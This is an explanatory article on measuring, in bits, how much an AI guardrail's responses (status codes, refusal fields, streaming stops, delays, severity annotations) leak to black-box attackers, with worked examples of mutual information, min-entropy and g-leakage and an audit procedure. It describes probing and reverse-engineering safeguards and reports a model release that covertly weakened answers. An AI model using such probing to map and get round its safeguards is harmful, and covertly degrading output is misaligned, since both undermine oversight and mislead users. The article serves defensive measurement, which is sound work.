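# Measuring how much a deployed safeguard leaks through its responses

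## What a guardrail is and what its responses reveal

A guardrail, also called a safeguard, screens the text going into an AI model or coming out of it and can block either. Most guardrails are classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to break a policy. These guardrails block the text when the score passes a cut-off. Companies also train the AI model itself to refuse harmful requests, but they add guardrails because that training sometimes fails.

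Anyone who triggers a block learns that the guardrail rejects the wording they tried, and they can change it and try again. Quantitative information flow is the branch of security theory that measures such leaks. It models a system as holding a secret and producing observations, and it calculates, in bits, how much the observations reveal about the secret. Before applying it to a guardrail, we have to identify what a caller can observe and what the secret is.

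### One request, stage by stage

In a typical setup, an input classifier checks each prompt that a developer sends to a commercial model through its programming interface (API). If the prompt passes, the model writes a reply, and an output classifier checks that reply before or while the developer receives it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried replacing separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt alone and then checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes. In a later version, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A flag from the first classifier doesn't block anything, so the caller sees no sign of it except perhaps a longer wait.

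The caller sees a reply with some fields attached, and the fields differ between companies. The table below draws on Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The status is the number a web server sends with every reply, such as 200 for success or 400 for a bad request.

| What happened | Azure OpenAI | Claude API |
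|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the prompt | Status 400, error code "content_filter" | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no text |
| The model declines in its own words | Status 200, ordinary text | Status 200, ordinary text |
| A classifier stops a streaming reply partway | Status 200, partial text, finish reason "content_filter" | Status 200, partial text, stop reason "refusal" |
| Everything passes | Status 200, full text | Status 200, full text |

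On Azure, the status code alone shows whether the prompt or the reply was blocked. The Claude API returns 200 in every row, but a caller can usually tell the two apart by checking whether any text arrived. Most of its refusals also include a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation. Azure also returns the category that triggered the filter.

When a reply is streamed, the caller can also see where it stops. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a new verdict after every token (a word or piece of a word), so a service that stopped the text at the first bad verdict would show the caller almost exactly which words triggered the stop. A classifier that checks tokens in batches reveals the location less precisely.

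Some interfaces return a coarse score. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes an interface that gives the caller a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) for each of four kinds of content, along with a true-or-false field for whether the filter acted.

Response time can also reveal information about a guardrail. A request blocked at the input stage may get a faster reply because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, though the screening itself adds a little time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that 90% of calls finished in under 100 milliseconds in load tests of one production guardrail. Anthropic's API can also retry a refused request on another model. If the refusal came before any output, the wait for the first byte then includes the time spent on the declined attempt.

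If Azure's filter fails or times out, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error field recording this, so the caller learns that the guardrail was off for that query.

Together, these observables make up the response channel. A developer with an API key gets every field, whereas someone using that developer's app gets only what the app passes on. But an attacker can open a developer account if the service sells them to anyone.

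### The attacker

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and works through the interfaces open to ordinary users. In the same taxonomy, query access means the attacker can submit inputs and receive the system's predictions as labels or confidences. NIST wrote these definitions for predictive AI rather than chatbots, but they fit guardrails well enough, since a guardrail is usually a predictive classifier running alongside a chatbot. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker much like NIST's, who sends queries and sees filtered replies but cannot see the rules, parameters or architecture. The operator may audit queries and cut off anyone who looks hostile.

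An adaptive attacker chooses each query based on the responses so far, and the full record of those responses is the transcript. A non-adaptive attacker sends queries from a list prepared in advance and learns less from each response. NIST uses "adaptive" differently, to mean attacks that take the system's defences into account.

The query budget is the number of queries an attack needs, or is allowed, to reach a stated chance of success. For example, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, capped their experimental attacks at 2,000 queries. Outside the laboratory, attackers are constrained by rate limits, account bans and money. Anthropic charges for refusals in three of its five named categories even when the model has written nothing, and says this is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It chose the categories where it measures few false refusals,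 so that honest users seldom pay for a mistaken refusal.

### What there is to find out

The most basic thing a guardrail's responses can reveal is that it exists. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) detected guardrails from outside with 100% accuracy, using HTTP fields, wording and timing. A summary by Mindgard, the security company involved in the research, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026), reports that they sent 40 prompts per system across 162 combinations of guardrail, blocking style and model, with no false alarms on the unprotected controls. The researchers assembled those combinations themselves, and guardrails could well be harder to detect in a live service with several overlapping defences.

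An attacker may also want to know which guardrail is in use, a problem that *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Knowing this helps because, if the guardrail is publicly downloadable, the attacker can study a copy without sending the target another query.

Another secret is whether the guardrail or the model refused, because getting past one takes different techniques from getting past the other. Some interfaces disclose this. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, for example, lists a separate response format for each. A guardrail that answers with a canned apology is harder to tell apart from a model declining politely. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that whoever runs the guardrail knows the canned text and can count blocks by exact match, while an outsider has to infer them.

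If a guardrail's refusals name a category, the categories it screens for are barely secret. If they don't, a caller can infer the categories by comparing how the system reacts to different kinds of prompt. Mindgard's results broadly matched what the guardrails' vendors say their products detect.

Operators commonly choose a guardrail's cut-off by its effect on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off for their first exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. An attacker can't infer the cut-off for a particular request from either percentage. But with Azure's annotations, a caller who sees "low" content pass and "medium" content blocked knows the cut-off to the nearest level. This is harmless if the caller is the customer who configured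 the filter, but the cut-off leaks if the customer's app forwards the annotations to its users.

The cut-off and categories are parts of the guardrail's secret decision rule. Yao and colleagues used responses from three commercial systems to train an imitation of their guardrails, and report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees.

The most damaging thing to find is a harmful input that the guardrail wrongly passes, and this has taken far more queries. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, look for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. Against the older pair of classifiers they found 13 in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, or about one per 113,000. The second rate is uncertain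 because it rests on only two finds, and both totals pool many people's efforts, so neither rate shows how many queries a single attacker would need. Still, both are far higher than Mindgard's 40 prompts, which suggests that how much a guardrail leaks can't be measured until someone specifies which secret an attacker is after.

All of these are secrets about the guardrail. A guarded model can also leak its own content when an attacker asks a series of innocent-looking questions and combines the permitted answers into knowledge that the policy forbids. The guardrail may apply its rules correctly every time, and the attacker may learn nothing about it. Limiting this kind of leak requires different measures from limiting what a refusal reveals.

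### Bits, entropy and the channel table

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Entropy extends the idea to uneven odds. If a secret takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. When the attacker is certain of the secret, the entropy is zero.

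In this theory, a channel is a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each possible response. Each cell holds the probability of that response given that secret, so every row adds up to 1.

Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin to choose between a strict guardrail and a lenient one, and an attacker who knows how both behave sends one borderline prompt. The strict guardrail reads the prompt and always blocks it. The lenient one reads only the model's reply, which varies between runs, and blocks the reply half the time.

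| Secret | Block | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. A pass removes all of it, because only the lenient guardrail lets this query through. A block only raises the probability of "strict" from one half to two thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits. A block happens three times in four, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits on average, and the query leaks 0.31 bits. This average reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information, one of several ways to measure leakage.

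How much a response leaks depends as much on the query as on the guardrail. If the attacker had asked for a bread recipe, both guardrails would have passed it, so the two rows would have been identical and the response would have leaked nothing. Each query has its own table, and a skilled adaptive attacker picks queries whose rows differ.

Extra detail in the response adds columns. The strict guardrail blocks before the model runs and the lenient one blocks afterwards, so a caller who times the responses can split "block" into "fast block" and "slow block". If timing always distinguishes the two, the rows no longer overlap and a single query reveals the whole bit, whereas the decision alone revealed less than a third of it.

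Repetition also works if the runs are independent. Each block doubles the odds in favour of "strict", so five in a row raise them to 32 to 1.

### Two questions

When the secret is a coin flip, leaking more bits per query means an attacker needs fewer queries. If the same were true of a deployed guardrail, an operator could measure the leakage and calculate how many queries an attack will need. Kaneko and Baldwin report such a relation for attacks on language models. They measure the bits leaked per query as the mutual information between what the attacker sees (the observable signal) and what the attacker wants to infer (the target property), and find that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to it. However, the signals they varied were answer text, token probabilities and visible reasoning, not a guardrail's blocks or delays. The relation may also not hold for guardrails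 because an attacker can learn many bits about the boundary between blocked and allowed inputs without finding a harmful input that gets through.

The other question is whether users will tolerate what an operator does to reduce the leakage. Anthropic faced this question in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it reversed the policy within about a day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It added that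 an invisible safeguard could be narrower and so affect few innocent requests. But honest users could not tell a weakened answer from a real one. Anthropic switched to visible refusals that gave a reason, and warned that these users might have more permitted requests refused while it refined the classifiers.

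## Ways to measure leakage

Mutual information is the oldest way to measure leakage, and it gave 0.31 bits for the choice between a strict and a lenient guardrail. Security theorists have largely stopped relying on it alone. The alternatives rest on different assumptions about the attacker's goal, and they can give widely different results for the same response. An example with slightly more outcomes than a coin toss shows where they differ.

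Suppose a guardrail rates the severity of every request from 1 to 16 and has a hidden cut-off k. It blocks a request of severity j if j is at least k, so a lower k makes it stricter. The operator chose k at random, so for the attacker each value from 1 to 16 is equally likely. The attacker knows the severity of each request they send (a generous assumption) and gets binary feedback, meaning they learn only whether the guardrail blocked the request.

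A request of severity 8 splits the possible values of k in half, since a block means k is between 1 and 8 and a pass means it is between 9 and 16. A request of severity 1 splits them very unevenly, because the guardrail blocks it only if k is 1, which happens one time in sixteen.

### Mutual information

Write p(x) for the probability that the secret has the value x, and p(y|x) for the probability of response y when it does, which is one cell of the channel table. The attacker's entropy is H before the query and H(y) after response y. In these symbols, mutual information is:

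I = H − [sum over responses y of p(y) × H(y)]

Sixteen equally likely cut-offs have an entropy of 4 bits. Whether the guardrail blocks or passes the severity-8 request, eight cut-offs remain, so the entropy falls to 3 bits and the request leaks 1 bit. For the severity-1 request, a block leaves one cut-off and 0 bits of entropy, while a pass leaves fifteen cut-offs and 3.907 bits. The average remaining entropy is 15/16 × 3.907 = 3.663 bits, so the request leaks 0.337 bits on average.

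In communication, entropy is the average number of bits a sender needs to transmit the secret with the best possible code, and the largest mutual information a channel allows is the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably over many uses. But an attacker isn't receiving a message that someone encoded to get through. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information suits the limit of many uses of a channel, not an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs.

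### The chance of a correct guess

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, described mutual information as the field's emerging consensus and then argued against it by comparing two small programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zeros, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. By mutual information, the second is slightly worse, because it leaks 9 bits and the first leaks about 8.17. But someone who sees the first program's output can name the secret at least one time in eight, while someone who sees the second's has one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing it.

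Entropy can stay high even when one value is very likely to be right, so the entropy that remains after a leak is a poor measure of how likely an attacker is to guess the secret in one try. Fano's inequality, the standard way to convert remaining entropy into a minimum chance of error, doesn't help much. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, Smith calculated that the inequality gives a minimum chance of error of only 81%, while the true chance is above 99.9999%.

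Smith proposed measuring the threat directly. Vulnerability is the probability that the attacker guesses the secret in one try, and min-entropy leakage compares vulnerability before and after the response:

V(before) = the largest p(x)

V(after) = sum over responses y of the largest p(x) × p(y|x)

Min-entropy leakage = log₂ [V(after) / V(before)]

A leak of 3 bits therefore makes a correct guess eight times as likely. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the nine-bit program still leaks 9. The measure considers only one guess, but m guesses are at most m times as likely to succeed as one. So if a practical number of guesses is dangerously likely to succeed, a single guess already has a noticeable chance.

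In the cut-off example, the vulnerability starts at 1/16. The severity-8 request raises it to 1/8, which is a leak of 1 bit. The severity-1 request also raises it to 1/8. A block, with probability 1/16, makes the attacker's guess certain to be right, and a pass, with probability 15/16, leaves a 1/15 chance of guessing right, so the overall chance is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

For the severity-1 request, a block multiplies the attacker's chance by 16, which is 4 bits, and a pass multiplies it by 16/15, which is 0.093 bits. Mutual information in this example is the average of these two bit values, weighted by how often each response occurs, which is only 0.337 bits. Min-entropy leakage averages the multipliers themselves, which gives exactly 2, and then takes the logarithm. A rare but very revealing response therefore counts for much more in min-entropy leakage than in mutual information.

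*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies to Smith's argument by observing that the comparison depends on the uniform prior. If the attacker already knows that the secret is not one of the values the all-or-nothing program prints in full, that program reveals nothing, and the nine-bit program makes guessing easier. This is correct and is a reason to state the prior, but it doesn't make mutual information a better guide to the risk of a single guess.

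Min-entropy leakage also has a weakness, which Smith pointed out. By this measure, testing one candidate password and asking whether a number is above or below a threshold both leak 1 bit, although a series of threshold questions finds the secret far sooner. The severity-1 and severity-8 requests differ in the same way. Four requests that each halve the remaining possibilities always find k, whereas an attacker who works upwards from severity 1 may need fifteen. For someone planning a series of requests, mutual information is the better guide here to which one to send first.

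### What a guess is worth

An attacker may not need k exactly. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage to cover attackers who profit from a guess that is close, or partly right, or right within a few tries. The analyst writes down a gain function g(w, x), which is the value to the attacker of guessing w when the secret is x. Vulnerability then becomes the best expected gain:

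V_g(before) = the largest, over guesses w, of [sum over x of p(x) × g(w, x)]

V_g(after) = the average of the same quantity over responses, with p(x) updated after each

g-leakage = log₂ [V_g(after) / V_g(before)]

With a gain of 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else, this is min-entropy leakage again.

Suppose a guess within one level of k counts as correct. Before any query, an attacker who guesses any level from 2 to 15 is right with probability 3/16. After the severity-1 request, the attacker is certain to guess correctly if it is blocked and has a 3/15 chance if it passes, so the overall chance is 1/16 + 3/16 = 4/16. This is 4/3 of the original chance, so the request leaks log2(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The severity-8 request doubles the original chance to 6/16, so it leaks 1 bit.

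A gain function can also penalize mistakes. Suppose a correct guess of the exact cut-off scores 1, a wrong guess scores −0.1 because it risks a ban, and declining to guess scores 0. With no information, a guess has a negative expected score, so the attacker declines. After the severity-8 request, a guess has an expected score of 1/8 − 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.0375. After the severity-1 request, the attacker guesses only if the guardrail blocked it, which happens with probability 1/16 and reveals the exact cut-off, so the expected score is 1/16 = 0.0625. This attacker therefore prefers the severity-1 request, even though it ranks far lower by mutual information. Smith similarly observed that an all-or-nothing leak may be worse when wrong guesses raise an alarm, because the attacker knows when not to guess.

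The ratio is useless in that case, since the gain before the query was zero. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) also measures leakage as a difference, V_g(after) − V_g(before). In one of its examples, a program reveals one password at random from a database of 1,000 ten-bit passwords. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing some user's password rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both are leaks of 10 bits by the ratio, but only the second increase matters in practice. For a fixed prior and gain function, the ratio and the difference always rank two channels in the same order. But the difference can be expressed in money, so an attacker can compare it with the price of a query.

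### The worst case over attackers

An operator seldom knows what attackers believe or what they want. Capacity avoids the problem by taking the largest leakage over all prior beliefs. For min-entropy leakage it has a simple formula:

Capacity = log₂ [sum over responses y of the largest p(y|x)]

Capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel table. Min-entropy leakage always equals capacity under a uniform prior, so the two are equal in the cut-off example. Capacity is also an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

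Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, derived the same formula in a different way and called the result maximal leakage. They assumed the attacker wants some property of the secret, but the designer doesn't know which. The property may be only statistically related to the secret, as a password is to the rhythm of someone's typing. A maximal leakage of L bits guarantees that seeing the response multiplies the chance of guessing any such property by at most 2 to the power L. The guarantee still holds if the attacker picks the property after seeing the response, needs only an approximate answer or takes several guesses. It also means a response with two possible values leaks at most 1 bit about anything.

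Both flags in the example have a capacity of 1 bit. The mutual information at severity 1 was 0.337 bits because the prior was uniform. An attacker who thought k had a 50% chance of being 1 would gain a full bit from the same request.

The guarantee fails when gains can be negative. The cautious attacker's expected gain rose from zero to a positive number, an infinite ratio, on a channel with a capacity of 1 bit. Capacity can also make a faint signal look larger than mutual information does. Issa and colleagues prove that capacity is never below mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it. For a two-valued signal that is wrong 49% of the time, their formulas give about 0.029 bits of capacity and 0.0003 bits of mutual information, a ratio of about 99.

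### Counting guesses

Guesswork drops the single guess and counts how many an attacker needs on average. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, define it for an attacker who asks "is the secret x?" for one value after another until the answer is yes. The best strategy is to go from the most likely value to the least likely. With the probabilities in that order,

Guesswork = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

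Finding the right cut-off among sixteen equally likely ones takes 8.5 guesses on average. The response to the severity-8 request reduces this to 4.5, and the response to the severity-1 request reduces it only to 7.56. Leakage can be measured as the drop in the average number of guesses or as the logarithm of the ratio of the averages before and after the response.

Guesswork counts guesses of the form "is k equal to 5?", so it can differ from the number of queries an attack needs. This guardrail answers only questions of the form "is k at most 5?", and four such answers are enough to find k. Smith's objection to averages also applies, because the expected number of guesses can be very large even when the first guess has a fair chance of success. Worst cases are also harder to compute. Kurri and colleagues found a formula for the largest proportional fall in guesswork that a given response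 can cause, but they found one for the average over responses only for a two-valued secret whose signal is sometimes missing.

These measures are related. Alvim and colleagues (2014) showed that guesswork and mutual information are both additive g-leakages for suitable gain functions. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information*, placed mutual information in a family of measures with a parameter α. In one branch, α = 1 gives Shannon mutual information and the limit of very large α gives min-entropy leakage. They interpret α as the attacker's attitude to risk. In that limit, the attacker is risk-neutral and cares only about the average chance of being right, while lower values describe an attacker who loses more from having given the truth a small probability. On this reading, Smith's dispute with the older consensus was partly about what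 kind of attacker to expect.

### The example in full

If the guardrail returned the margin, j − k, with its decision, the attacker, who knows j, could calculate k by subtraction, whatever the severity of the request.

Or suppose the interface hides the decision, but replies to a severity-8 request tend to be fast after a block and slow after a pass, and the delay indicates the wrong decision 10% of the time. A 10% error rate adds 0.469 bits of noise, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. After a fast reply, each cut-off from 1 to 8 has a probability of 0.9/8 = 0.1125 of being correct. After a slow reply, each cut-off from 9 to 16 has that probability. The probability was 0.0625 before the reply, so it has risen by a factor of 1.8, and the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.8 = 0.848 bits.

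| Response | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage and capacity (bits) | g-leakage, within one level (bits) | Guesswork afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, severity 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Flag, severity 1 | 0.337 | 1 | 0.415 | 7.56 |
| Margin j − k | 4 | 4 | 2.415 | 1 |
| Delay, severity 8, wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 5.3 |

Published results confirm the column for min-entropy leakage. Smith proved that when the secret fully determines the response and the prior is uniform, the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible responses. Either flag therefore leaks 1 bit, since it has two possible values, and the margin leaks 4 bits, since it has sixteen. For a two-valued signal with error rate p, Issa and colleagues give a leakage of log₂ [2(1 − p)], which is 0.848 bits at p = 0.1.

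The margin reveals k completely, but it leaks only 2.415 bits to an attacker who needs to guess k only to within one level. That attacker already had a 3/16 chance of succeeding, so certainty is a smaller improvement than it would be for an attacker who must guess k exactly.

### Naming the secret, the prior and the gain

Now suppose the operator also tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put the classifier at the input or output stage, and that each refusal names the stage. The attacker sends a request of severity 16, which the guardrail blocks whatever k is. The refusal leaks 1 bit about the stage but nothing about the cut-off. All sixteen rows of the channel table for k are identical, with a half under "input" and a half under "output", so every measure in the table gives zero.

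The result changes if the operator's choices are linked. If the operator always puts strict cut-offs (1 to 8) at the input stage and lenient ones at the output stage, the same refusal leaks 1 bit about k to an attacker who knows this. Alvim and colleagues (2014) prove that a channel can't leak more than its own capacity about a correlated secret, whatever the correlation between the two secrets. A label with two possible values therefore can't leak more than 1 bit about k, however the operator arranges the layers.

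Changing the prior has just as large an effect on the measured leakage. An attacker who already knows that k is at most 8 learns nothing from another severity-8 request. The table shows how much the choice of gain alone can change the figure. The statement "This refusal message leaks 1 bit" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a secret, a prior and a gain, or states that the figure is a capacity and holds for all the priors and gains that capacity covers.

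A result from privacy research suggests that a response cannot be useful while leaking almost nothing about anything. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied people who send a company a processed version of their data for one task, such as checking a face, and want to reveal nothing else. They proved that if the processed data carry more than a given number of bits about the task, the data also leak at least that many bits about some other attribute. The proof assumes that the right answer to the task is always somewhat uncertain. Guardrail refusals are a different setting, but a message that helps an honest user fix a request must also carry information about something, so the operator has to decide which facts need protection.

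### One response against the average

Every leakage figure in the table is an average over the responses the attacker might see. An operator monitoring a live session needs to know how much the latest response revealed, which theorists call dynamic leakage.

The guardrail passes a request of severity 15 only if the cut-off k is 16, which happens one time in sixteen. The average leakage is 0.337 bits of mutual information, the same as for severity 1 by symmetry. But a block rules out only one candidate cut-off and leaks 0.093 bits, while a pass identifies the cut-off and leaks all 4 bits. An operator who had allowed 0.337 bits for the query would underestimate the leakage from a pass by a factor of nearly twelve, and the attacker would also have an answer to a request of severity 15.

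Leakage can be measured here as the entropy before the response minus the entropy after it, because the prior is uniform. With other priors, this subtraction can give absurd results. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) show this in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, with an example that carries over to guardrails. Suppose the attacker assigns probability 7/8 to k = 1 and 1/16 each to k = 2 and k = 3. A request of severity 1 passes, which rules out k = 1. The attacker's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the measured leakage is −0.33 bits, although the attacker has corrected a serious mistake.

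Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to using one probability distribution for two purposes. The attacker's belief determines which guess they make, but a separate baseline, the best available account of the truth in this run, should determine how well that guess scores. In the example, once the request has passed, the attacker's original guess, k = 1, has no chance of being right, while the new guess has a chance of one half. When both guesses are scored against the same baseline, the attacker has gained, so the leakage is no longer negative.

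An operator can also measure the most that a single response could leak. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) gives the formula for this worst case over all priors and all non-negative gains. For each response, the operator divides its highest probability under any value of the secret by its lowest, then takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the noisy delay, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, which gives 3.17 bits, compared with an average-case capacity of 0.848 bits. If an attacker was almost sure that k was above 8, one fast reply could raise the probability that k is 8 or below nearly ninefold. An exact flag has no finite limit because some cut-offs make a given answer impossible.

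### Coarser responses

The data-processing inequality is the main result that helps an operator reduce leakage. If an interface computes its output from a fuller response without using the secret again, the output can't leak more about the secret than the fuller response would have. This holds for mutual information, min-entropy leakage, g-leakage and capacity, because an attacker who had the fuller response could do the same processing themselves.

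If an app receives the margin and forwards only "blocked" or "allowed" for a severity-8 request, the leakage falls from 4 bits to 1. If it reports only which group of four the cut-off belongs to, the leakage falls to 2. Random errors also count as processing, so the delay leaks less than the flag it imperfectly copies. The inequality does not guarantee a reduction, however, and an app that translated the sixteen margins into sixteen different sentences would still leak all 4 bits. The inequality also does not apply if the processing creates a new signal, for example because the app takes longer to rewrite a block than a pass.

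The inequality also holds only on average, so it can fail in a single run. Soares and colleagues describe a program that reports a yes-or-no secret correctly two thirds of the time, followed by a privacy step that turns half of all "yes" reports into "no". When the truth is "no", the program can wrongly report "yes" and the privacy step can then change that report to "no". Someone who saw only the processed report would correctly guess "no" with 5/9 confidence, while someone who saw the original would wrongly guess "yes" with 2/3 confidence.

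The converse also holds, a result Alvim and colleagues (2014) cite from earlier work. If one channel never leaks more than another, for any prior and any gain function with values from 0 to 1, then it is equivalent to the other channel followed by some processing. An operator who replaces a response with something that isn't a coarser version of it will therefore leak more to at least one possible attacker. For example, the severity-1 flag leaks no more than the severity-8 flag by any measure in the table, but it can't be computed from the severity-8 flag. The cautious attacker, who guesses only when certain, does better with the severity-1 flag.

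## Estimating leakage from a running system

The calculations so far started from a fully known channel table, but nobody has one for a deployed guardrail. Even the operator, who has the code and the classifier's weights, usually can't derive how often a prompt will produce each response. An evaluator therefore has to run the system many times and estimate the leakage from its responses.

### The audit

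Suppose an operator wants to know how much its responses reveal about whether the cut-off is strict or lenient. The audit goes as follows.

1. Name the secret and the prior. Here the secret is "strict or lenient", with a probability of one half each.
2. Build two versions of the guardrail that differ only in the cut-off, with the same model, message templates and hardware.
3. Choose the queries, including borderline ones that the two versions might treat differently.
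4. For each query, pick a version at random, send the query and record the whole response channel: decision, message, status code, any score and the delay.
5. Estimate the leakage from each signal separately and from all of them together, since two signals can jointly reveal what neither reveals alone.
6. Report an interval, along with the secret, the prior, the measure and the queries it applies to.

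Building the versions is what gives the auditor the true answer for every response.

An estimator that finds nothing may be broken, so the audit also needs controls. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined privacy tests of language models that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. The tests used probes, which are small models trained to recover private information. A probe qualified only if it detected a leak known to exist and found nothing when the labels were shuffled. In one set of experiments, only 4 of the 24 required probes qualified, yet those four found leaks in 13 of 19 configurations. Those 13 findings stand because a leak found by a working probe is real even if other probes missed it. The paper rated the privacy of the other six configurations "undetermined" rather than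 passing them. For a guardrail, a suitable positive control would be a version that deliberately states its cut-off in one refusal out of ten.

### Counting responses

When a signal has only a few possible values, the auditor can count how often each one occurs. Suppose the guardrail screens the model's replies, which vary between runs. The strict version blocks a certain prompt in 620 of 1,000 runs, and the lenient version blocks it in 580. With two versions and two responses, the capacity formula reduces to log₂ (1 + difference in block rates), which gives log₂ 1.04, or 0.057 bits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.083, so the capacity is between 0 and 0.115 bits.

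The upper end of that interval is valuable, because it is evidence that this prompt leaks little through this signal.

Sampling noise also looks like leakage. If two identical versions each block half the time, their measured block rates would differ by about 1.8 percentage points on average over 1,000 runs each, which an auditor would read as 0.025 bits of leakage. The auditor can estimate the size of this false reading by shuffling the version labels and repeating the calculation.

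Counting fails when there are many possible responses. If the model words every refusal differently, nearly every message occurs once, so in a naive count each message appears to identify the version that produced it. The apparent leakage is then a full bit, even if the wording doesn't depend on the cut-off. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) simulated a system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs. Counting needed 35,016 examples to come within 5% of the error rate of the best possible guesser, while a method that compared each output with similar ones needed 333.

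### Training a classifier to guess the secret

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a faster way to estimate leakage. The auditor trains it on some of the recorded responses and measures how accurately it guesses which version produced each of the rest. Given a delay of 212 milliseconds, for example, it finds the most similar delay in its training data and names the version that produced that one.

Apart from sampling error, the classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on posterior vulnerability, because the best guesser does at least as well as this one. If the classifier picks the right one of two equally likely versions 60% of the time, the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.263 bits.

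With unlimited data, some classifiers are certain to approach the best possible accuracy on any system, but none is the fastest on every system. Cherubin and colleagues built an artificial example in which neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets, and counting needed fewer examples than nearest-neighbour classification. Their tool, F-BLEAU, therefore runs several methods and keeps the one whose estimate settles fastest.

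F-BLEAU does not provide confidence intervals, which matters for interpreting Cherubin and colleagues' test on European passports. The response times of these passports' chips had once revealed whether a recorded message came from the same passport, and researchers had proposed padding the delays. On the padded data, an older tool found no evidence of leakage for two of the passports, while F-BLEAU's classifier was right 51% and 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The dataset held only about 1,000 examples, and even if every one served as a test, chance alone would typically move the accuracy by 1.6 points. The 51% is therefore consistent with no leakage and the 54% suggests some, though Cherubin and colleagues take these results as proof that an attack exists.

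Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, extended the approach to attackers with other goals. They copy each training example in proportion to the gain from each guess. For example, if the secret is x and one guess has a gain of 5 and another a gain of 1, the response appears five times labelled with the first guess and once with the second. An ordinary classifier trained on the copies learns to make the guess with the highest expected gain. They also bound the error from testing on a limited sample. By their formula, about 4,700 held-out responses are enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,700. This margin doesn't include the gap between the auditor's classifier and the best possible one, which is much harder to bound.

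Accuracy can also miss a leak when one value of the secret is much likelier than the others. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the guardrail is strict, and sees a message that is three times as common under the strict version. The probability that it is strict rises to 25%, but "lenient" is still the best guess, so accuracy does not improve. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) instead scores the probabilities that the classifier assigns. The penalty for each response is −log₂ of the probability given to the true secret. The estimate of mutual information is the average penalty for always predicting the prior minus the classifier's average penalty.

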